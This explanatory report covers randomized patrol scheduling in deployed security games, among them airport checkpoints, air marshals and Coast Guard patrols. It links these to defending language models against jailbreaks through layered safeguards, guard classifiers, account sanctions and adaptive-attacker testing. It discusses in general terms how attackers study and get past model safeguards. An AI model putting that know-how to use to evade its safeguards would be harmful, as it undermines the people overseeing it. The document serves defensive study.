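# Randomized patrol scheduling in deployed security games and what it implies for defending language models

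## Background: guarding with too few guards, and guarding a language model

In randomized patrol scheduling, a computer chooses where guards go each day by a weighted lottery. The method comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Security agencies have used it since 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program named ARMOR to place road checkpoints. US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers later adopted related programs. Some researchers now apply the same branch of game theory to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people regularly try to persuade to break their safety rules.

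*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes an airport with 60 to 70 million passengers a year, many inbound roads, and too few officers to watch everything at all hours. Screening every car and every terminal would take far more staff and hold up travellers. So the police have to decide which roads will have no checkpoint and which terminals will have no dog team on any given morning.

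A fixed timetable is the worst answer, because anyone who watches for long enough learns where the gaps are. The airport police had previously alternated their checkpoints, but an observer who has seen that pattern repeat can predict the next arrangement just as well. Asking officers to improvise does not help much either. Pita and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people had difficulty producing random sequences, and they report that security officials already knew their hand-made schedules had this problem. Choosing among roads with equal probability is also not enough, because a road to a crowded terminal should have a checkpoint more often than a road to a car park. Somebody has to work out how probable a checkpoint should be on each road.

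### One guard and two doors

A building has two doors and one guard. The front door leads to a safe and the back door to a storeroom. The *defender* is whoever sets the guarding plan, and the *attacker* is the burglar who wants to get in. Each night, the defender's plan places the guard at the front with a probability of 70 percent and at the back with a probability of 30 percent. This plan is a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over the possible ways of guarding. The *draw* is the result of the random choice on a particular night, for instance "back door". The mixed strategy can stay the same for months while the draw changes from night to night.

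*Coverage* is the probability that a guard is at a given target when the attacker strikes. Here it is 70 percent for the front door and 30 percent for the back. With only one guard, the defender cannot raise coverage at one door without lowering it at the other.

With more guards, the draw selects a whole deployment at once. Pita and colleagues give an example with three checkpoint sites and two checkpoints to place. Sites A and B matter much more than site C, so the program might choose A and B together 70 percent of the time, A and C 15 percent, and B and C 15 percent. A and B are then each covered 85 percent of the time, and C 30 percent. Site C still gets a checkpoint sometimes because an attacker would soon notice a site that never had one.

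The case for randomizing is easiest to see by comparing a guard who alternates between the doors with a guard who tosses a fair coin every evening. Over a year both spend about half their nights at each door, and a tally of the two would look much the same. But a burglar who has watched the alternating guard knows where he will be tomorrow, while a burglar who has watched the other guard knows only that the odds are even. Everything that randomization buys the defender lies in that difference.

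*Surveillance* is the attacker's observation of the defender before the attack, and the models behind patrol software assume it happens. In a *Stackelberg security game*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender commits to a guarding plan first, and an attacker who has studied the plan then chooses a target. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, describes an attacker who learns the defender's strategy and plans carefully before striking.

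### Two assumptions

Two assumptions do most of the work in this reasoning.

The first assumption is that the attacker knows the probabilities but not today's draw. In the airport model, the adversary knows the mixed strategy the police have chosen but is unsure where the checkpoints actually are. This assumption is generous to the attacker because it gives him the entire policy, so a defender who accepts it doesn't need to keep the plan secret. It is also strict, because the draw must stay hidden until the attacker has committed himself. If a burglar can see through a window which door the guard is at, randomizing the guard's position is useless because the burglar will go to the other door.

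The second assumption is that the attacker makes one attempt and loses heavily if he fails. In the airport model, each adversary either picks one road or does not attack, and he receives a large negative payoff if the police catch him. Pita and colleagues allow that a captured attacker may still gain something from the publicity, but being under arrest prevents him from trying another road the next day. In the basic model, the game ends after the attacker chooses one target, though Sinha and colleagues mention variants in which defender and attacker meet repeatedly.

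Random patrols protect much less if a burglar who finds the guard can walk away unpunished and try again the next night. A front door guarded 70 percent of the time is unguarded about three nights in ten. Those are poor odds for a burglar who goes to prison if he guesses wrong, but one who loses only an evening can expect to get in within a week or two.

When an attacker can try repeatedly, how often the defender runs the lottery also matters. A *fresh draw* is a new random selection for every attempt, and a *fixed draw* is one selection kept across attempts. If the guard holds the same post for a month, a burglar who meets him at the front door on Monday can use the back door on Tuesday. If the defender draws afresh each night, the burglar learns nothing on Monday about where the guard will be on Tuesday, but he gets another chance. The distinction matters little in the airport model, where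 the attacker comes only once, but it is hard to avoid for a language model, which answers the same user many times a day.

### Jailbreaks and the layers of defense

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Much of what makes it useful to a chemist or a network engineer would also help someone who means harm, so developers set limits on what it should provide. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards.

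Some jailbreaks matter much more than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it gives the attacker beyond other available tools, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. In the building analogy, a burglar with a master key would rate as more serious than one who slipped into the storeroom once. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the scale yet.

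Developers do not rely on any single safeguard to stop all of this. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats as the layers against misuse for cyberattacks.

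*Refusal training* works inside the model. After the model has acquired its general abilities, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests. The model produces these refusals by the same process as every other answer, without a separate component standing guard. Services commonly generate answers with some randomness, so a request that is refused once may get a different reply when the user sends it again. The refusal layer therefore already includes a kind of random draw on each attempt, although nobody put it there as a defense.

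A *guard classifier* is a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys such systems under the broader name of guardrails and sorts them by where they act. Some check the prompt before it reaches the main model, some check the answer before the user sees it, and some read the main model's internal signals while it runs. Some look at a single message and others at the whole conversation. When a guard blocks something, the service substitutes a stock refusal. A jailbreak therefore succeeds only if it gets past both the model's own training and the guard.

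Like airport security, guards of this kind cause delays and stop innocent people. They also take up computing hardware. Wang and colleagues measure wrongful stops as the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks. A provider could block nearly every jailbreak by blocking nearly every request, but that would include nearly all the harmless ones. OpenAI warns users of Astra that its extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

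*Account-level measures* act on the user instead of the message. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model. Account-level measures also include sanctions. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, reports that when ChatGPT's safeguards flag an attempt to obtain sexual material involving children, the service removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report.

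This last layer bears directly on the assumption that failure hurts the attacker. When a model refuses a request or a classifier blocks it, the sender loses little beyond the time it takes to write another message. Any serious penalty for a failed jailbreak will have to come mostly from account-level measures.

### Adaptive attackers and attack success rates

An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to the particular defense in place, but researchers often test defenses against weaker attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defense that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, describes three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a defense exists, the second knows that one is running but not which rule it follows, and the third, the adaptive attacker, knows the rule and can rework the attack against it. The paper claims no robustness against the third, and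 its experiments test only the first.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) recounts how defenses that looked robust against a fixed collection of attacks repeatedly failed once attackers optimized against the defense as deployed. The attacker in a security game is adaptive by definition, because he studies the patrol plan before he moves. A jailbreak defense tested only on off-the-shelf attacks has therefore not been tested against the kind of attacker that the airport's patrol schedules are designed to stop.

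An attacker who "knows" a randomized defense might know only the probability of each option, or might also know which option was drawn this time. Patrol theory assumes the attacker knows only the probabilities. A test of a randomized language-model defense should specify which kind of knowledge its attacker had.

The usual measure of how well attacks do is the *attack success rate*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the fraction of tested requests that an evaluator, typically another program, judges successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed, when researchers usually count the fraction of *goals* that an attacker achieves. One team may send a single prompt for each harmful goal, while another sends hundreds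 and counts the goal as achieved if any one of them works, yet both will publish an attack success rate. The paper likens comparing their figures to comparing the two-year survival of patients on one treatment with the three-year survival of patients on another.

An attack success rate is meaningful only as the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Coverage in a patrol model describes a single attempt, so its nearest counterpart is the attack success rate at one attempt. The rate at a hundred attempts corresponds to the chance that a burglar gets in at least once in a hundred tries.

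### Why look to patrol scheduling

People compare the two problems because in both the defender moves first. Police choose a checkpoint policy, and someone planning to attack the airport can watch it for weeks before acting. An AI company trains a model, puts classifiers around it, writes its account rules and releases the system to the public, and then anyone who can open an account can study it. Game theorists have spent years working out how a defender should choose a policy when it knows an opponent will look for weak points.

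A language model provider could randomize its defenses as patrols do. Suppose it has several guard classifiers that each miss different jailbreaks, and it cannot afford to run all of them on every message. It could pick one at random. A jailbreak's coverage would then be the probability that the chosen classifier catches it. The provider could draw a new classifier for every message, or draw one for each account and keep it for the life of the account.

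Researchers have already applied the basic security-game framework to AI. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, explicitly take their model's structure from the security-game literature. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding weaknesses and how much on repairing them, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, apply the framework within a single conversation, where the defender commits to a response and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt.

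Both models keep the airport's order of moves, but each changes one of its two assumptions. Han and Zhu's attacker sees the actual response, while the airport's attacker sees only the odds. Majumdar and Chavan's attacker chooses how much to search, and no single attempt decides the outcome.

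## How a randomized schedule is computed

Moving first is an advantage in many games, even though the attacker sees the defender's plan and the defender sees nothing of the attacker's. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) shows why with a small game. A leader chooses row a or row b, and a follower chooses column c or column d. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

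| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **b** | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players choose at the same moment, the leader should play a, which gives a higher payoff than b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays c and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to b and the follower knows it, the follower's best reply is d and the leader gets 4. The leader does better by committing to the worse row because the commitment changes what the follower does.

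The leader does better by committing to a lottery. If the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so he plays d, and the leader averages 4.5. If the follower could see how the coin landed before choosing, he would answer a with c and b with d, and the leader's average would drop to 3.5.

The leader can do better than the even mix. If she plays a with probability p, the follower expects p from column c and 2(1 − p) from column d, so he prefers d as long as p is below 2/3. While he plays d, the leader's payoff is 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p, so she should make p as high as she can without causing him to switch to c. At exactly 2/3, the follower expects the same from either column, but the leader gets 4.67 if he plays d and only 2.67 if he plays c.

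A lot therefore depends on how the follower breaks ties. Patrol software uses the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which is the defender's best commitment when the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The standard defence of this tie-breaking assumption, which seems optimistic, is that the leader can usually move slightly off the tie and make the follower strictly prefer the reply she wants, as An and colleagues repeat. If the leader plays a 66 percent of the time, d is worth 0.68 to the follower and c only 0.66, and the leader still gets 4.66.

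Commitment reliably benefits the leader only if she can commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A player who has to announce "rock" before a game of rock, paper, scissors will lose. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, cite a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that the ability to commit to a mixed strategy never lowers the leader's equilibrium payoff.

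### Targets, coverage and payoffs

A security game has the same structure, with places to attack instead of columns. The planner lists the targets and chooses a coverage cₜ for each target t, somewhere between 0 and 1. If each guard can protect one target at a time, the coverages cannot add up to more than the number of guards. Each target also has four payoffs. Ordóñez and colleagues give this example for a single target:

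| | Target guarded | Target unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The expected payoffs from an attack on target t are averages weighted by coverage. Write D for the defender's payoff and A for the attacker's, with a small c for "covered" and a small u for "uncovered":

D(t) = cₜ · Dᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Dᵘ(t)

A(t) = cₜ · Aᶜ(t) + (1 − cₜ) · Aᵘ(t)

With the figures in the table and coverage of 50 percent, the attacker expects to gain 10 and the defender expects to lose 7.5. At 75 percent coverage, the attacker's expected gain falls to zero, but the defender would still lose 1.25 on average from an attack, because one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

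These formulas involve only the target that is attacked. If the attacker bombs Terminal 1 while it is unguarded, the loss is the same whether the dog team was at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. This simplification makes very large games solvable.

A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of a coverage plan and a rule that gives the attacker's choice of target under every possible plan. In equilibrium, no other plan gives the defender a higher payoff against that rule, the rule always selects a target with the highest expected payoff for the attacker, and ties go to the target that is best for the defender. Ordóñez and colleagues note that such an equilibrium exists in every Stackelberg game, but one may not exist if ties go against the defender. In the leader's game above, if ties go against her, she wants p as close to 2/3 as possible without reaching it, and no such closest value exists.

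### One patrol and two terminals

In a simple example, an airport has one patrol and two terminals, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker who will strike once. He gains the value of the terminal he attacks if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded, and the defender loses whatever he gains. The attacker knows the probability that each terminal is guarded and attacks the one where he expects to gain more.

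| Coverage of first and second terminal | Expected gain at first | Expected gain at second | Defender concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% and 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 66.7% and 33.3% | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Guarding only the valuable terminal sends the attacker to the other one. Splitting the patrol evenly leaves the valuable terminal too exposed. The best plan makes the attacker indifferent between the two. If c is the coverage of the first terminal, the second has coverage 1 − c, and indifference requires

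10(1 − c) = 5c

so c = 2/3. Any movement away from this point helps the attacker. With 70 percent coverage on the first terminal he attacks the second and expects 3.5, and with 60 percent he attacks the first and expects 4.

Coverage of 2/3 and 1/3 is proportional to the two terminals' values, but the best coverage is no longer proportional once a third terminal worth 2 is added. Keeping 2/3 and 1/3 on the first two terminals and never guarding the third limits the attacker's expected gain to 3.33. Proportional coverage would be about 59, 29 and 12 percent, and the attacker would expect 4.12 from the first terminal. The attacker will notice that nobody guards the third terminal, but he can gain only 2 there, less than he expects from either of the others.

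With a second patrol, the least valuable terminal also needs some coverage. The same indifference calculation over all three terminals gives coverage of 87.5, 75 and 37.5 percent, and the attacker's expected payoff is 1.25 at each. How often to guard a target therefore depends on its value, the other targets and the number of patrols.

### Several kinds of attacker

Police rarely know what kind of attacker they will face. Pita and colleagues give the example of a 20 percent chance of a well-financed, hard-core attacker and an 80 percent chance of an amateur. Each *type* of attacker has its own table of payoffs, and the police know how likely each type is but not which one they face. Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. The police still carry out a single patrol plan, so they need the one that does best on average, given that each type may respond differently.

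The computation is manageable when there is only one attacker type. For each target, the planner finds the best patrol plan among those that would lead the attacker to choose that target, then keeps the best plan overall. The search for each target is a *linear program*, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums and which computers can solve quickly. This is the Multiple-LPs method of Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lists their 2006 work among earlier studies of how hard optimal commitments are to compute.

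With several attacker types, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. The older approach was to merge all the types into one composite attacker, a step called the Harsanyi transformation. Each action of the composite attacker is a list of what every type would do, for instance "the professional attacks Terminal 1 and the amateur attacks Terminal 4". With k targets and n types there are kⁿ such lists. Eight terminals and four types make 4,096 lists, and the Multiple-LPs method must solve a linear program for each one.

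### The DOBSS program

ARMOR, the airport program, was built around an algorithm that avoids merging the attacker types. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) calls it DOBSS, for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. The algorithm is easiest to follow if we start with a single attacker type.

Number the defender's possible deployments i and the targets j. Let xᵢ be the probability of deployment i. Let qⱼ be 1 if the attacker chooses target j and 0 if he does not. Dᵢⱼ and Aᵢⱼ are the defender's and attacker's payoffs when deployment i meets an attack on target j, v is the best expected payoff available to the attacker, and M is a very large number. The program is then:

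maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ xᵢ qⱼ

subject to

1. Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ between 0 and 1
2. Σⱼ qⱼ = 1, with every qⱼ either 0 or 1
3. 0 ≤ v − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qⱼ)M, for every target j

The program maximizes the defender's expected payoff. Constraint 1 requires the probabilities in the defender's randomized plan to add up to one. Constraint 2 requires the attacker to choose exactly one target. The attacker doesn't need to randomize, because once the defender's plan is fixed, every target in an optimal random mix is also optimal on its own.

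Constraint 3 has two halves, which together ensure that the attacker chooses a target with the highest expected payoff for him. The left half requires v to be at least as large as his expected payoff from every target. The right half requires v to be no larger than his expected payoff from the target he chooses, because 1 − qⱼ is zero for that target. For the other targets, M is so large that the right half has no effect.

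In the two-terminal airport, the attacker expects 5 from the first terminal and 2.5 from the second under an even split, so the left half of constraint 3 requires v to be at least 5. Setting q to 1 for the second terminal would make the right half require v to be at most 2.5, which is impossible, so he must attack the first. If two targets tie for the attacker's highest payoff, constraint 3 permits either. The program then selects the one the defender prefers, because it maximizes her payoff, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium's favourable tie-breaking needs no separate constraint.

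To add more types, Paruchuri and colleagues give each type its own payoffs, q and v, and repeat constraints 2 and 3 for each. The defender's payoff becomes an average over types, weighted by each type's probability. All types face the same lottery x.

The objective still multiplies two unknowns, xᵢ and qⱼ, and standard solvers handle such products badly. Paruchuri and colleagues replace each product with a new variable zᵢⱼ. For each attacker type, the z values form a table with a row for each deployment and a column for each target. The entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each column's total must be at least qⱼ, which puts all the probability in the column of the target that type attacks. Each row's total equals xᵢ and replaces it in constraint 3. Each row's total must also be the same for every type, because the police follow the same plan whichever type they face. The result is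 a *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial and free software can solve it.

Treating the attacker types separately gives the same solution as combining them into one composite attacker, whose action is a list with one choice for each type. When the defender's plan is fixed, the amateur's gain from a target doesn't depend on where the professional would have struck. If one type's choice were not his best, changing that entry alone would improve the list. The best list is therefore the one in which each type makes his own best choice, and it can be found without writing out all the combinations.

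For eight terminals and four types, DOBSS needs 32 yes-or-no variables. These can still combine in 4,096 ways, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of types. But the solver can discard whole groups of combinations once it shows that none can beat a solution it has already found, whereas the Multiple-LPs method has to check every combination.

Pita and colleagues timed both methods on the largest game they had built for the airport. In it, the police choose among 784 deployments of dog teams, and each attacker type chooses among eight terminals. They tested seven versions of the game, taken from one week of actual deployment. DOBSS solved the game within 80 seconds for four attacker types, the minimum the police had asked for. The Multiple-LPs method solved it for two types but exceeded the 20-minute cutoff with more.

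Paruchuri and colleagues also measured how much a defender loses by ignoring the advantage of moving first. They compared DOBSS with a method that finds the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game, using simulated games in which a robber chooses among houses on a patrol route. The two methods did equally well with two or three houses, but with four the simultaneous solution was worth almost 8 percent less to the defender on average.

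### Making larger games solvable

DOBSS works well with many attacker types but badly with many guards, because it needs a separate row for every possible deployment. Assigning ten air marshals to a hundred flights, with at most one marshal per flight, would require about 17 trillion rows. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a program, ERASER-C, that uses one row per target instead. ERASER-C can work directly with the coverage probabilities because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is covered.

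Jain and colleagues compared the three methods on randomly generated games, averaging over 30 trials. Two of their results, in seconds, show where each method struggles:

| Game | ERASER-C | DOBSS | Multiple-LPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 targets, 5 guards, 1 attacker type | 0.044 | 11.74 | 3.06 |
| 10 targets, 1 guard, 4 attacker types | 0.244 | 0.524 | 5,138 |

DOBSS was slower than the older method with one type of attacker but gained an advantage as types were added. ERASER-C was fastest in both cases. It produced a schedule in under 15 minutes on real flight data covering up to 2,571 flights in a week, with as many as 500 hypothetical marshals.

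A program that works with coverage alone may produce coverage that no real schedule can deliver. Jain and colleagues give an example with one marshal and three flights, where the only legal tours are flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. Covering flights 1 and 3 at 50 percent each and flight 2 not at all looks feasible, but every tour includes flight 2. ERASER-C therefore also assigns a probability to each legal tour, and a flight's coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the tours that include it. The program also limits how many tours each field office can staff, since a marshal in New York cannot board a flight leaving Los Angeles.

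The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, needed a different kind of compression because boats make round trips through a port and can work more or less thoroughly at each stop. An and colleagues first merge patrols that visit the same areas, in any order, if the most effective activity in each area is the same. They then delete any patrol that covers the same areas as another but less effectively. In their small example, merging reduces five patrols to three, and deletion leaves two.

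### Drawing the schedule

Solving the game gives the police a coverage probability for each terminal, and the last step is to use those probabilities to choose a specific deployment at random. In the example of two patrols and three terminals, the coverage was 87.5, 75 and 37.5 percent. Every deployment leaves out exactly one terminal, so the computer should leave out the first 12.5 percent of the time, the second 25 percent and the third 62.5 percent. It picks a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 62.5, the patrols go to the first and second terminals. The other two deployments take up the rest of the range.

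The Coast Guard's system, PROTECT, adds a second draw. After drawing a merged patrol, which may match several actual routes, it picks one of those routes at random. An and colleagues give each route the same probability to make the boat's order of visits as hard to predict as possible. They describe this as a first step, since how best to make surveillance difficult was still an open research problem.

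ARMOR solves a new game for each time slot on each day, because passenger numbers and other conditions change the payoffs. Officers can ask for another schedule drawn from the same probabilities, though Jain and colleagues report that they rarely do. An officer who kept redrawing until the schedule looked right would replace the computed probabilities with his own preferences.

### What "optimal" means

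Pita and colleagues claim only that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, provided the payoffs are accurate. An optimal schedule can still leave the airport badly exposed, just as the defender's best plan in the two-terminal example still concedes 3.33. The solution also assumes that the attacker always picks his best target. The Coast Guard's system relaxes this assumption by using quantal response, a model in which the attacker is more likely to pick better targets but does not always pick the best one.

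Some inputs can have little effect on the schedule. When Pita and colleagues varied the proportions of two attacker types in a game with two checkpoints, the optimal probabilities did not change while each type's share stayed between 10 and 90 percent. The attackers' payoffs are a bigger worry. Jain and colleagues had to rely on security experts' estimates because they could not get the payoffs from the attackers.

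A wrong estimate can make the computed plan worse than a coin toss. Suppose the second terminal is worth 8 but the experts put it at 5. The plan covers it a third of the time, so the attacker goes there and expects to gain 5.33. With the right figure, the defender would have covered the first terminal 56 percent of the time and the second 44 percent, and the attacker's expected gain would have been 4.44. If she had ignored the experts and tossed a fair coin each morning, it would have been 5.

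## The airport, coast guard and wildlife systems

An agency that schedules patrols by computer has to choose a source for its payoff estimates, describe its guards and targets, decide who may change a schedule, and choose a model of the attacker. Airport police, air marshals, airport security staff, the Coast Guard and wildlife rangers each made these choices for their own programs. The computer scientist Milind Tambe worked on all five programs, which start from the same game, in which the defender commits to a lottery and the attacker responds.

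### ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport

ARMOR consists of two programs built on the same core. The airport police began using one in August 2007 to place road checkpoints and the other in November 2007 to assign dog teams to terminals. A six-month trial ended in February 2008, and the police kept the software. For security reasons, it runs on computers with no network connection.

To schedule checkpoints, an officer enters how many are available in each time slot, how long a slot lasts and how many days to schedule. To schedule dog teams, the officer enters the number of teams for each day. Officers do not normally enter payoffs. Security experts gave the researchers confidential formulae that calculate payoffs from conditions such as passenger load, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain. Jain and colleagues explain that ARMOR stores these payoffs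 for a wide range of conditions and looks up the ones that fit the day.

The payoffs also account for the fact that checkpoints miss some attackers. Heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to spot, so a checkpoint on a busy road is worth less than one on a quiet road. If officers at a checkpoint would stop only half of all attackers, and a road has a checkpoint 80 percent of the time, an attacker on that road has a 40 percent chance of being caught.

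Each time slot is a separate game against several possible types of attacker. The real number of types is secret. When the police receive new intelligence, they can raise the payoff of a threatened target, change the probabilities of the types or add a new type. The program then computes a new mix.

The officer sees the randomly drawn schedule as a spreadsheet, with a row for each time slot and a column for each checkpoint or terminal. The first schedules for the dog teams prescribed patrols in great detail, and the officers disliked them. They preferred a coarser schedule that left them room to respond to events.

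Officers can override the program in three ways. A *forced checkpoint* must appear at a given place and time, a *forbidden checkpoint* must not, and an *at least one* constraint requires a checkpoint somewhere in a chosen set of slots. Pita and colleagues included these options because police sometimes have intelligence about a particular road that the program lacks.

Overrides can undo the randomization. In the earlier example with two checkpoints for sites A, B and C, the computed mix put a checkpoint at C 30 percent of the time. If an officer forbids a checkpoint at C, the two checkpoints must go to A and B, so the schedule for that slot is no longer random. If the officer did this every Monday, a patient observer would learn that C has no checkpoint on Mondays.

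ARMOR therefore shows a warning when an officer forces a combination that has little or no probability, or forbids one that is very likely. The officer can still keep the constraint. Pita and colleagues left subtler interactions between overrides and the computed mix for future work. A series of small changes could presumably still produce a pattern without any of them triggering a warning.

Officers rarely used the overrides. Jain and colleagues report that the officers chose not to modify the schedules. According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues in *Security Applications*, having the option still gave the police enough confidence in the system to adopt it.

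The attacker in ARMOR's model knows the checkpoint probabilities for the time slot, chooses his best road without error, and attacks once. A real observer sees only the checkpoints and has to infer the probabilities from them. He can infer the probabilities that result from what the police actually do, including any overrides, but the claim that the program's schedule is optimal doesn't cover probabilities changed by overrides.

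### IRIS and GUARDS

The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. The targets are flights instead of roads, and the attacker chooses one of them. The new difficulty was the number of payoffs. A test on one week of real data involved 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, so planners would have had to enter 10,284 numbers.

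In IRIS, planners instead rate attributes of flights, grouped under threat, vulnerability and consequence. Factors that could matter include the number of passengers, the countries a flight serves and whether it passes over densely populated areas. The program combines the ratings into a value for each flight, though the exact calculation is confidential. In the same test, the ratings took 114 entries, and that number does not grow when airlines add flights. Planners can edit the value of a single flight if they have specific intelligence about it, though Jain and colleagues say this is seldom necessary.

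Planners also enter how many marshals each office has and what counts as a legal tour, and the flight details come from existing databases. The program returns an assignment of marshals to flights in the format the Service already used. Planners may draw several schedules using the same computed probabilities, or reassign marshals by hand, which gives them more freedom to depart from those probabilities than a single printed schedule would.

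IRIS later switched from DOBSS to a faster solver because DOBSS could not handle so many possible combinations of flights. Shieh, An and colleagues identify the new solver as ASPEN in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*. The attacker is still assumed to know how likely each flight is to carry a marshal and to choose the best flight for his purposes.

GUARDS (Game-theoretic Unpredictable and Randomly Deployed Security) attempted to do this for the whole Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which protects US airports. Travellers see the passenger screening, but Pita, Tambe and colleagues, in *GUARDS*, describe hundreds of security activities that compete for the same staff. An, Pita and colleagues (2011) put the potential scale at more than 400 airports.

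ARMOR's game represents only whether a place has a guard. The TSA also has to decide what its staff should do there, and different activities may suit different threats. GUARDS therefore uses a new kind of game with many defensive activities and a compact description of the many possible threats. As with ARMOR and IRIS, the researchers had to build the game from security experts' knowledge, and they assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Staff were testing an early version at the Pittsburgh and Los Angeles airports in late 2009.

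### PROTECT in the Port of Boston

The Coast Guard has used PROTECT in the Port of Boston since April 2011. Its boats protect targets such as critical waterfront infrastructure but cannot stay at any of them around the clock.

The researchers first treated every target as a separate stop and let a boat travel from almost any target to any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets. It also ignored that a crew can watch several neighbouring targets at once, and the crews felt micromanaged by the schedule. The researchers then grouped nearby targets into *patrol areas*, and used nine of these in their experiments based on Boston.

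A patrol in PROTECT is a sequence of areas with an activity at each. It starts and ends at the base and must fit within a time limit. In one sample schedule from An and colleagues, a boat leaves the base at three in the afternoon, carries out activity C in area 5, activity A in areas 6 and 8, and activity B in area 9, then returns through the same areas. Some activities take longer and are more likely to stop an attacker, so a boat can visit many areas briefly or a few thoroughly.

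Because activities differ in effectiveness, PROTECT calculates a target's coverage by multiplying the share of patrols that include it by the chance that the activity there would stop an attack. If half of all patrols include a target and the activity there has a 60 percent chance of stopping an attack, the target's coverage is 30 percent.

The Coast Guard enters the number of boats, the targets, the effectiveness of each activity, the time limits and the geography of the port. A contracted company of risk analysts supplied the payoffs for each target, considering economic damage, injury and loss of life. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the game is *zero-sum*, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Estimating the two sides' payoffs separately takes more work. ARMOR's game is not zero-sum.

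PROTECT then draws a patrol for each day and picks the starting hour at random with equal probabilities. The user can accept the schedule or add constraints and run the program again.

Users did not always recognize randomness. One noticed that over a 60-day test no patrol had started at four in the morning or four in the afternoon, and asked whether the program had a fault. With 24 possible starting hours, the chance that a particular hour never comes up in 60 draws is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8 percent. On average, nearly two hours would be missing, so the two empty hours did not indicate a fault. Another user complained that patrols kept returning to one area, but that area was worth ten times as much as the ones they rarely visited. The researchers eventually prepared a briefing on probability for people without a mathematical background.

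### Quantal response

The attacker in ARMOR's model can switch targets after a tiny change in coverage. In the airport with two terminals worth 10 and 5, he always attacks the first terminal if its coverage is 66 percent and always attacks the second if it is 67 percent. A real attacker who estimated coverage from weeks of watching could hardly be that precise.

PROTECT uses *quantal response* instead, so its attacker sometimes picks a worse target, though large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If Uᵢ is his expected payoff from target i, the probability that he attacks it is

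qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all targets and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly differences in payoff affect the attacker's choice. When λ is zero, the attacker ignores payoffs and picks a target at random. As λ grows, his choice approaches that of a perfectly rational attacker.

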